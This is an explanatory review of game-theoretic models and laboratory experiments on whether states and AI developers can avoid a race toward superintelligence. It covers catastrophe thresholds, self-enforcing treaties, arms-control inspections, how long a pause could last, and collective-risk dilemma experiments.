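In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is worth 0, the same as a rival's victory at maximum enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be worse than that. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. The paper defines superintelligence as an AI system that greatly outperforms people in virtually all economically relevant domains. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1, while C has no upper limit. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if a pausing state wins.

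The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. However, the derivations are short enough to check, and the thresholds follow from the assumptions.

There are four thresholds, two for each state. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Let s be the safety level of a racing state, here 0.85, let σ measure technological uncertainty, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. A state prefers to pause if its rival pauses when

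C ≥ [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−B))q − 1,

and prefers to pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)](e^B − 1)q − 1.

Both thresholds are higher for the laggard, since its rival is more likely to win. Depending on which thresholds C passes, the states end up in one of four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both to race. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these ranges for C:

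| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In an even race, a mutual pause becomes stable once the states consider a catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and each would pause regardless once the ratio reaches 8.9. Both ratios are low if catastrophe means extinction. Greater uncertainty about the technology lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2 at σ = 0.2, for the same reason that low decisiveness makes states more careful in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

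The word "moratorium" suggests more restraint than the model includes. When both states pause, one of them still wins, with the same probability as if both had raced, and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. The calculation therefore supports taking full precautions, assuming they work. It doesn't show whether a state should accept an indefinite ban, under which nobody would win.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful, which would bring a stable moratorium closer. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls, summit declarations and new safety institutes. These show that concern has spread since 2023, but not what value of C a government uses when it decides whether to race.

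### Which game is it?

People who think that countries must race often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument with payoffs of 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one does. These payoffs rest on the beliefs that artificial general intelligence is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that a hostile winner would threaten national survival, and that others are racing or will race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that a race for such an advantage would risk great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, so a state that puts its survival first should want a mutual halt. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as an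 assurance game.

The title of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* names only one game, but according to Roussel and colleagues the model covers both games and depends on beliefs about costs and timing. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding cumulative shared risks to the race could create conditions for cooperation. Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem in terms of what each party expects others to do, which covers both games.

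The disagreement is mostly about the payoffs, and three assumptions account for most of it. One is the size of the winner's advantage. In the even race above, a mutual pause is stable once C reaches 1.6 if W is 1, and once C reaches 0.8 if W is 0.7. If W is 0.3, it is stable even at C = 0, because the prize is too small to justify a 15% risk of losing everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely, and the benefits of moving late also suggest that the winner's advantage would be limited.

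How fast rivals can respond also matters. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, each state chooses once, so a state that races against a pausing rival keeps its advantage to the end. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, a rival sees the defection at once and can match it. The defector then gets little more than the payoff from joint racing, so a large prize for leading is less tempting. The prisoner's dilemma therefore describes a race better when leads are secret and decisive than when they are visible and easy to close.

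The second assumption is that a loss of control hurts everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which disaster harms only the developer that skimped on safety. A private loss deters racing more directly than a shared one. Suppose that in the two-developer example, racing carries a 20% chance of a loss L that falls on the racer alone. Whatever the rival does, pausing is better if L is above 5 and racing is better if L is below 5, so an assurance game never arises. Pausing alone does not protect a developer if the loss is shared and one racer is enough to cause it.

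Whether a firm can reduce the risk by itself also depends on which firms cause it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the leading firm's capability, so only the leader can reduce it alone.

The third assumption concerns the size of the lead. In the last row of the table, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time. With C set to 1, it would pause if it were sure that the laggard would too. But the laggard prefers to race whatever the frontrunner does, since racing is its best hope of winning, so the frontrunner races as well. The frontrunner has the incentives of an assurance game, while the laggard has those of a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance would not persuade the laggard to pause. That would take a penalty for racing or a share of the winner's benefits, which amounts to lowering W.

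A state can be far behind its rival without becoming reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. It found that a laggard holds back until it catches up if it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version found that a wider gap raises the danger when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

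Together, the models imply that a race to build advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma only if the parties consider disaster unlikely, or bearable compared with the value of winning. A party that gives real weight to extinction is probably not in one. But each party acts on its own estimate of the danger, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers who have no concrete experience of rogue AI are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Governments that think this way will act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true payoffs are those of an assurance game.

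### Warnings that rivals don't believe

Evidence of danger might correct such estimates, but a developer that warns its rivals also stands to gain if they slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two AI laboratories, each with a private system for detecting risks. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that receives a warning may suspect that the sender has exaggerated it to gain an advantage.

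The model has two main results. First, because laboratories fear losing their place in the race, they set their risk threshold for acting so high that even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. Second, a laboratory that discloses only its most alarming evidence to make a warning more forceful can damage trust in shared evidence. A warning is most credible when the recipient can almost verify it independently. This favours tests that a rival can repeat on its own systems over alarming results that only the sender can inspect.

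Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race in which a limited AI disaster persuades all sides that the danger is greater than they had thought. The pressure to deploy first remains, and under some conditions the disaster speeds up the race. That could happen if each developer thinks it is more careful than its rivals, because the more dangerous the technology looks, the more each will want to keep the others from building it first. The paper proposes changing the payoffs. According to the paper, a disaster would slow the race only if it were severe enough that governments imposed liability or required the winner to share its gains.

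## Models of agreements that enforce themselves

A government can make companies liable for a disaster or force a winner to share its gains, but nobody has that power over governments. No state can therefore be forced to join a treaty or to comply after joining, as Harstad (2024) explains in *On International Cooperation*. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party finds it worthwhile to join and comply without a higher authority to compel it. Harstad argues that getting states to comply can be harder than getting them to join, because a state joins once but can cheat on any day, and its partners will go on complying until they notice.

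### Why coalitions stay small

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) used a coalition model to study which countries would join an agreement. The number of members, the terms they set and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another. A simple version has ten identical countries that each choose how much pollution to cut. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Each unit cut by any country is worth 1 to every country.

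A country acting alone cuts one unit, because cutting more would cost it more than the 1 it gets back per unit. If all ten countries do this, total cuts are 10 and each country earns 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If they instead maximize their joint payoff, each country cuts 10 units, because the benefit to all ten counts. Total cuts are then 100, and each country earns 100 − 50 = 50.

Each country now decides whether to join a coalition. The coalition's m members consider how their cuts benefit one another, so each cuts m units, while outsiders still cut 1.

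| Members | Total cuts | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

In a coalition of three, each member earns 11.5. A member that left would also earn 11.5 outside the remaining coalition of two, so each is just willing to stay. A fourth member would earn 14 inside and 15.5 outside, so it would leave. By leaving, it reduces its own cuts by three units, and the other three members, who no longer take its benefit into account, each cut one unit less. The leaver therefore loses 6 in benefits but saves 7.5 in costs.

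A country that leaves a coalition of m countries loses 2(m − 1) and saves (m² − 1)/2, so it stays only if m is 3 or less. Harstad shows that this limit doesn't depend on the cost or value of a unit. It doesn't depend on the number of countries either, so three members secure a smaller share of the possible gains as that number grows, from about 12% with ten countries to about 0.1% with a hundred. Barrett (1994) concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource.

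A pause between two or three leading AI powers looks more promising by this reasoning, since the largest stable coalition could include all of them. But the figure of three depends on the shapes of the cost and benefit curves. The model also assumes that danger falls smoothly with each unit of restraint. If there is a known threshold instead, a larger coalition can be stable.

### What would make a coalition larger

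The simplest remedy is a penalty on outsiders. A country that leaves a coalition of all ten earns 81.5 instead of 50, so a penalty of 31.5 would be enough to keep it in. Split among the nine remaining members, that is a loss of 3.5 for each to inflict. But penalties such as trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. Each of the nine would earn 8.5 more if the tenth returned, so a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would reduce their own earnings by more than that. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

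A minimum participation clause can achieve the same result without a penalty. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten countries join, a country that refuses earns 9.5 instead of 50, so it has good reason to sign. This assumes that the others would give up the treaty if one country refused. The other nine would each earn 41.5 by keeping the treaty, instead of 9.5, so the tenth may expect them to drop the clause and let it free-ride. Requiring everyone to join also gives a veto to any party that doubts the danger.

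Countries can set the minimum lower. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why countries that want to free-ride would accept such a rule. In their model, countries settle on a binding minimum that leaves some of them outside. The ten-country example suggests why this might appeal to them. With a minimum of seven, members earn 27.5 and outsiders 51.5. Every country would rather be outside, but members still earn much more than the 9.5 they would get without a treaty.

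When countries deal with each other repeatedly, they can punish cheating by withdrawing their own cooperation. Suppose the ten countries face the same choice every year, and any cheating ends cooperation for good. A country that cheats earns 90.5 in the first year, because the other nine are still cutting 10 units each, and 9.5 in every later year. Compared with complying, it gains 40.5 once and then loses 40.5 a year. So it will comply if it values all later years together at least as much as the present one. The same condition applies to any number of countries.

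The weakness is the punishment, which reduces everyone's earnings from 50 to 9.5. After a violation, all ten countries would have reason to forgive it and start again, and a potential cheater can foresee this. Barrett's second model allowed only punishments that the parties would not want to renegotiate, and its results for large groups were just as discouraging as those of his first.

Harstad describes a threat that may be easier to believe. If one country stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement, hoping the holdout will join the next one. Countries that expect to renegotiate soon invest less in clean technology, because a country that can cut emissions cheaply will have to accept a tighter limit. The short agreement therefore lowers their investment, which hurts the free rider too. In Harstad's model, this threat can support coalitions of well over three countries.

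All these punishments require a later round, so repetition offers little protection against a breakout (a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to restraint) if the breakout gives that party permanent control.

Among identical countries, payments to reluctant parties can enlarge the coalition, but only if the payers have committed themselves to staying. When a fourth country joins the coalition of three, it loses 1.5 and the original members gain 7.5 between them, so they could easily compensate it. But after paying, each original member would earn 13.5 inside the coalition and could earn 15.5 by leaving. The four members earn 56 altogether, less than the 62 needed to make all of them content to stay.

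Payments are more useful when some parties have much more at stake than others. *Side payments* simulated climate clubs using data on countries' emissions, wealth, populations and vulnerability. One or two large emitters could start a club that grew to cover a substantial share of global emissions if the worldwide benefits of cuts were at least about three times the costs. The clubs grew larger if new members helped to pay.

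### Promises that are easy to keep

The three members in Barrett's model would comply perfectly with their treaty. Yet total cuts would rise only from 10 to 16, when 100 was possible. A good record of compliance may therefore mean only that a treaty asked for little, which is the central argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

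Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties even though violations are rarely punished, and who had concluded that punishment matters little. They compare this to a school board member who finds that orchestras play just as accurately after a cut in rehearsals and might decide that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras had switched to easier pieces. States also choose what to attempt, so high compliance may only show that their treaties require little. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

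Their model of a trade agreement shows that larger tariff cuts need harsher punishments to enforce them. Without an agreement, two states would each set a tariff of 100%. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from complying. A threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to support a 5% cut. Even a threat to end cooperation forever supports a cut of at most 37.19%, at an interest rate of 5% per period.

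Downs and colleagues also argue that many arms and environmental treaties were shallow, while trade rules gained stronger enforcement as they became more demanding. This historical argument is less certain than the model because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues concede that some apparently deep arms treaties had no enforcement provisions, though they suspect that the decline of the Soviet Union made those treaties easier to keep. Still, a developer's perfect record of publishing safety reports would be weak evidence that it would keep a promise to stop training its best model.

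### Inspections that reveal too much

A state cannot punish cheating that it doesn't notice, and agreements that demand more make cheating more tempting. States could solve this problem by letting inspectors in, but rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why with a model in which one state could secretly arm and another monitors it.

In each period, a secret arms programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. Let S be what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and let V be how much better off the arming state is if it succeeds than if its rival punishes it. The monitoring state can offer up to S as a reward for compliance and withdraw it when it discovers cheating. If the states do not discount the next period, some reward will deter cheating when

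[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λV − k.

With λ = 0.1, S = 10 and k = 1, the chance of detection must be at least 22% if V is 40 and at least 67% if V is 80. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies already provide that chance of detection, the states need no inspections.

If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. The inspected state would lose nothing by opening up, and both sides would avoid the losses from conflict. But an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If inspections reveal too much, the monitoring state gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal, which limits how much transparency the other state can safely allow. If the monitoring state requires 67% transparency and the other can safely allow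 only 50%, no inspection regime will satisfy both, even if neither wants an arms race.

The severity of the conflict depends partly on which secrets lie close to what the agreement controls. Checking a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons would require visits to a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning that material into weapons could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small, quick and easy to disguise. Secretive governments have more to lose from either kind of visit. Coe and Vaynman found the conflict in negotiations between the world wars, during the Cold War and over Iraq's weapons.

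AI could be a hard case, because a data centre that trains advanced models may also hold the models, unpublished research and military work. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and adds that some arms treaties rested partly on each side's acceptance that neither would dominate. Such acceptance may not be possible in a race that could give the winner a lasting monopoly.

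*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI could make an agreement easier to monitor, but the same information could give a rival a military advantage, so better technology will not necessarily help. The most useful tools for checking AI development would detect a banned training run while revealing almost nothing else.

### How long a pause could last

Monitoring that is good enough at the start of a pause may become inadequate later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader.

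Copying slows as the follower catches up, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its original lead. In a simplified version, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed a, and copying closes a share δ of the gap G each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a) months. If copying initially contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research, the follower takes twelve months to close a six-month lead.

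In the full model, the follower's research also speeds up as its computing power and capability grow. Gan chose the remaining inputs to match a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower takes about a year to catch up. The leader can therefore pause alone for at most 12.0 months before the follower overtakes it. If finishing first also ends the danger from the rival's programme, pausing alone for that long lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the follower's programme instead runs to completion, the chance falls only from 99% to 94%.

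Both countries can pause for longer if they pause together, because the gap between them stays fixed. But they keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a breakout that starts later proceeds faster. This shortens the response window, the time a party has to answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. For a breakout by the follower, the window falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two.

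Gan then gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks the pause and its rival doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. But if a country discovers in time that its rival has broken the pause, it resumes development too and both get 1.0. A country that breaks the pause therefore gains 0.7 if it isn't discovered in time and loses 1.5 if it is, so a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it.

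Suppose monitoring would uncover a breakout at an average rate of m times a month. The chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m is 0.383/w. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m cannot exceed about 0.056. The countries can reach a 32% chance of discovery within that limit only while the window is at least 6.9 months, which it is until month 18.9.

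| Assumptions | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| A response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| The leader's breakouts also speed up, and become decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress | 12.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
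| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matching safety research helps by making the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose if it ends. The 31.8 months are effectively the full length of Gan's 36-month pause, because a breakout after that point could not overtake the leader before the scheduled restart. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause of five years.

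These dates follow from assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. The dates also change sharply when he replaces the game's milder risks with the scenario's. Under the scenario's risks, a race is at first so dangerous that a country would rather keep waiting than resume development, even if it caught its rival cheating. Its threat to respond becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe from one country developing at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth less and lasts only until month 0.1.

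Even in the baseline, 68% of breakouts would succeed at the minimum level of monitoring. That level deters a country that weighs the payoffs as Gan does, but a government that feared a single successful breakout would want much more monitoring. The model also assumes that a follower wins a strategic advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the final level of capability first, so the breakout would matter only if the follower could exploit its temporary lead.

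Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out the security cost of transparency, which Coe and Vaynman consider the most important obstacle. If that security cost rose in proportion to monitoring and exceeded about three quarters of the resource cost, no agreement could begin under Gan's formula.

The finding that a growing stock of chips shortens the warning time is more robust than any of the dates. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the baseline agreement would last only until month 10.9. Gan takes this growth as given, but a treaty could also stop both countries from adding computing power, which would keep the warning time from shrinking in this way.

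## Laboratory experiments with people

The countries in Gan's model calculate the value of each option and choose the best one. To find out how far real people depart from such models, researchers have volunteers play collective-risk dilemmas for money. The researchers change one condition at a time and count how many groups reach the target.

### Failing by a few euros

The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues developed the standard version of the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They put students into thirty groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all their remaining money. The risk was 90% for ten groups, 50% for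 another ten and 10% for the last ten.

| Risk of loss | Average earnings if everyone gives €20 | Average earnings if nobody gives | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

In the last two rows, the students had little financial reason to reach the target. At 10%, reaching it would have cost them €16 each on average. At 50%, reaching the target made no difference to their average earnings, so it appealed only to students who disliked gambling.

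The first row is harder to explain. Every student stood to gain from success, yet half the groups fell just short of the target. Groups that fail lose the most money when they fail narrowly. If a group stops at €114, its members have given an average of €19 each and have a 90% chance of losing the other €21, so they can expect to keep €2.10 each. They would have done better by giving nothing, and far better if three of them had each given €2 more to reach the target.

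The failing groups reached neither of the model's equilibria, which are to hit the target exactly or to give nothing. They behaved as if they accepted that the target was worth paying for but hoped somebody else would supply the last few euros. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) reports a later experiment in which 15 new groups of six played by the same rules at 90% risk. Nine succeeded in their first game. Even with a known target, a known risk and a large gain from cooperating, groups of strangers succeed only a little more than half the time.

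### How much uncertainty a group can bear

Milinski's students knew that €120 was enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg made the threshold uncertain, and cooperation collapsed. Players still cooperated when only the size of the disaster was uncertain.

Two years later Barrett and Dannenberg tested how narrow the range has to be. Their model, described earlier, puts the dividing line at a range of 15.8 units. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold averaged 150 in all five versions, so no group could reach it with cheap chips alone. Each student first proposed a group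 target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. The students then decided once how many chips to buy, and afterwards a computerised wheel picked the threshold.

| Threshold | Distance from the average | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | None | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | ±3% | 4 of 10 for certain, and the other six with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
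| 140 to 160 | ±7% | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | ±10% | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | ±33% | None, though one group cut its risk by 7% | 18% |

Success disappeared between the second row and the third, where the model puts the dividing line. The model predicts zero contributions in the last three rows, but players still contributed. Most players facing the widest range bought either no chips or exactly ten, the number of cheap chips available. Ten cheap chips cost a player €1 and brought €0.50 to everyone, so buying them helped the group at a small loss to the buyer. Players kept buying cheap chips but gave up on the expensive ones needed to prevent the disaster.

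The last column is relevant to voluntary commitments. Players in all five versions could pledge what they liked, and nobody enforced the pledges, but the versions differed in whether keeping a pledge was in a player's interest. In a questionnaire after the game, players facing no uncertainty or a narrow range reported using pledges mainly to signal what they meant to give, while those facing wider ranges reported using them mainly to get others to give more. Barrett and Dannenberg drew all the players from the same student population, so the difference probably comes from the incentives rather than the players' honesty. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's promise to pause is easier to believe if the developer would want to keep it once its rivals had kept theirs.

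*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a companion experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg found that even a threshold at an unknown point led players to give more than they did when there was no threshold and the harm grew with each unit they withheld.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

Barrett and Dannenberg's players chose once, and the range of possible thresholds never changed. Real parties may learn where the danger lies only as they approach it, after they have formed habits. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore gave some groups a warning mid-game. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia, most of them young adults, and used Milinski's rules, with groups of six and $40 for each player. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money for certain.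 Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower. Each row below covers ten groups.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total given | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
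| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Groups that received the precise warning gave significantly more in the last five rounds than groups that stayed uncertain, while the vaguer warning made no clear difference. But the rise in the chance of success, from 42% to 61%, was not statistically significant. The groups that received the precise warning had given somewhat more than the other uncertain groups before it arrived, probably by chance, so the warning didn't cause the whole difference in total contributions.

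Groups that received the precise warning also left themselves no margin. Only two of the ten groups gave $132 in total, or $22 each, which would have guaranteed that each member kept $18. The typical group aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left a 50% chance of disaster. Giving $20 instead of $22 saved each member $2 but lowered their expected payoff by $7, from $18 to $11.

The "collapse" in the second row needs careful interpretation. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that a perfectly cooperative group facing a range of $0 to $240 would give only about $107, because safety beyond that point costs more than it is worth. Such a group would still face disaster 56% of the time. The real groups gave $101, close to this joint optimum and far above the Nash equilibrium of $11. They failed often mainly because full safety cost more than it was worth, and free riding contributed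 little. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment tests free riding more cleanly, because its payoffs made full safety worthwhile for the group in every version.

The same arithmetic explains why uncertainty looks less harmful here than in the 2014 experiment, where almost no group facing the widest range had any chance of reaching the threshold. Here the threshold could lie anywhere from $0 upwards, so every dollar contributed raises the chance of reaching it, and a total of $101 gives a 42% chance. In the 2014 experiment the widest range ran from 100 to 200 chips, so a group's first 100 chips did not improve its chance at all.

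A warning can also show that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested this with 750 online participants in groups of five. Each participant had 40 tokens worth £0.50 each. Some groups faced a threshold of 100 tokens, half of their total, and others a threshold of 150, or three quarters. A group that missed its threshold lost 90% of what it had left.

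When groups knew the threshold, all of them reached 100 but only 64% reached 150. Members who share the cost equally keep 20 tokens each at the lower threshold and 10 at the higher one, compared with 4 if nobody gives, so the incentives still favoured success at 150, but less strongly. Knowing the exact threshold may therefore not be enough when reaching it is expensive. When the higher threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, only 28% of groups gave 150.

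The warned groups began believing that the threshold lay between 50 and 150. Halfway through, they learned that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. Their contributions rose sharply in both cases, but only 28% and 36% of them, respectively, reached 150, no better than groups that had faced the uncertain higher threshold from the start. They had little room to catch up, because five players who can each give 4 tokens a round can give at most 100 in five rounds. A group that had given 60 by halfway needed 90 of those 100, and a group that had given less than 50 could no longer reach 150. The warning did help groups reach the lower mark of 100 tokens. All those that received the more precise warning reached it, compared with 80% of those that received none, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

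The two experiments differ on how far uncertainty must fall before people change course. In the 2014 experiment, a range of ±3% worked and one of ±7% didn't. In the 2025 experiment, ±10% raised contributions and ±30% didn't. Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change* reports the researchers' estimate that uncertainty must fall to within about 10% of the true value. That figure is ambiguous, because Hurlstone and colleagues use "10%" both for a range of 108 to 132, which is ±10% around its midpoint, and for one of 145 to 155, which is only about ±3%.

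No single percentage could hold for every game, because the tolerable range depends on the size of the loss. The experiments support the model's prediction that a dividing line exists, but they cannot show where it lies for advanced AI.

Unlike all these players, AI developers also have no stated range for the threshold with known odds inside it. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether this makes matters worse. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some researchers found that groups did better when they knew the odds of each possible threshold than when they knew nothing about them, while others found no significant difference.

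### Announcing intentions

Groups that fail narrowly might do better if members could tell one another what they planned to give. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested this, along with the effect of inequality, in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*. They put 240 students into groups of six, with €40 each, a target of €120 and a 50% risk of loss if they missed it. A computer set the contributions for the first three rounds. In half the groups it took €2 a round from everyone. In the others it took €4 a round from three players, who became the poor, and nothing from the other three, who became the rich. Every group entered the fourth round with €36 in the account. In half the groups of each type, players could make non-binding announcements after the third and seventh rounds of how much they meant to give.

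| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

The equal groups without announcements did better than Milinski's groups at the same 50% risk, of which one in ten succeeded. The forced start probably explains part of the difference, because a group that has made some progress has more to gain from continuing than it had from starting. Once everyone has paid €6, reaching the target leaves each player with €20, while stopping leaves an average of €17.

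Inequality removed that reason for half the players. A poor player entered the fourth round with €28 and could expect to end with €14 on average by giving nothing more. If everyone gave €2 a round from then on, the poor player would also end with €14. The poor therefore gained from success only if the rich paid more than an equal share of the remaining cost. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich did pay more, and rich and poor players had each given about €20 by the end. In those that failed, the rich had given €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. Ninety per cent of the poor players thought that the rich should give more in the later rounds, compared with 62% of the rich.

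Rich players contributed more early on in groups that succeeded, giving an average of €3.17 in the fourth round, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Tavoni and colleagues read this as evidence that early leadership is decisive. They may be right, but they did not assign some rich players to lead and others to hold back, so the successful groups may just have happened to include more generous players.

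The small number of groups also limits the conclusions. With ten groups in each cell, the difference between five successes and two could easily be luck. The evidence for an effect of announcements is stronger because the effect appears in both rows. In total, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with announcements and 7 of 20 without them. Players also mostly did what they had announced.

These results fit the broken pledges in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. Announcements helped when players knew the target and wanted to meet it if others would. When wide uncertainty about the target turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, players could make the same announcements but did not follow through on most of them. Players in an assurance game can settle who contributes what by talking, but talking doesn't remove the temptation to free-ride.

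Breaking a distant target into nearer ones may also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and others in which groups had to reach an intermediate threshold by the middle of the game. Contributions rose towards the midpoint, fell sharply after it and then rose again, and groups became modestly more likely to meet the final target.

### Simple signals and larger groups

Players may not need to announce how much they will give. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020), players answered a few yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they thought the group would reach its target and whether they wanted it to give more. Each player then saw only the majority's answers. The players were 351 students in Kunming, China, in groups of 3, 7 or 11. Each could give up to 4 units a round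 from an endowment of 40. The group needed an average of 20 units per player, and failure carried a 50% risk of losing everything.

| Group size | Success without questions | Success with questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just over 50% | Over 90% |
| 7 | Over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | About 10% | About 20% |

Success rates fell steeply as groups grew, with or without the questions. The questions roughly doubled the success rate at every group size, but at the largest size Wang and colleagues had only eight groups with the questions and eight without, so the improvement there amounts to about one extra successful group. They repeated the experiment with 126 volunteers in northern China and 112 from 33 countries and report similar success rates, so the main result is less likely to depend on one city's students.

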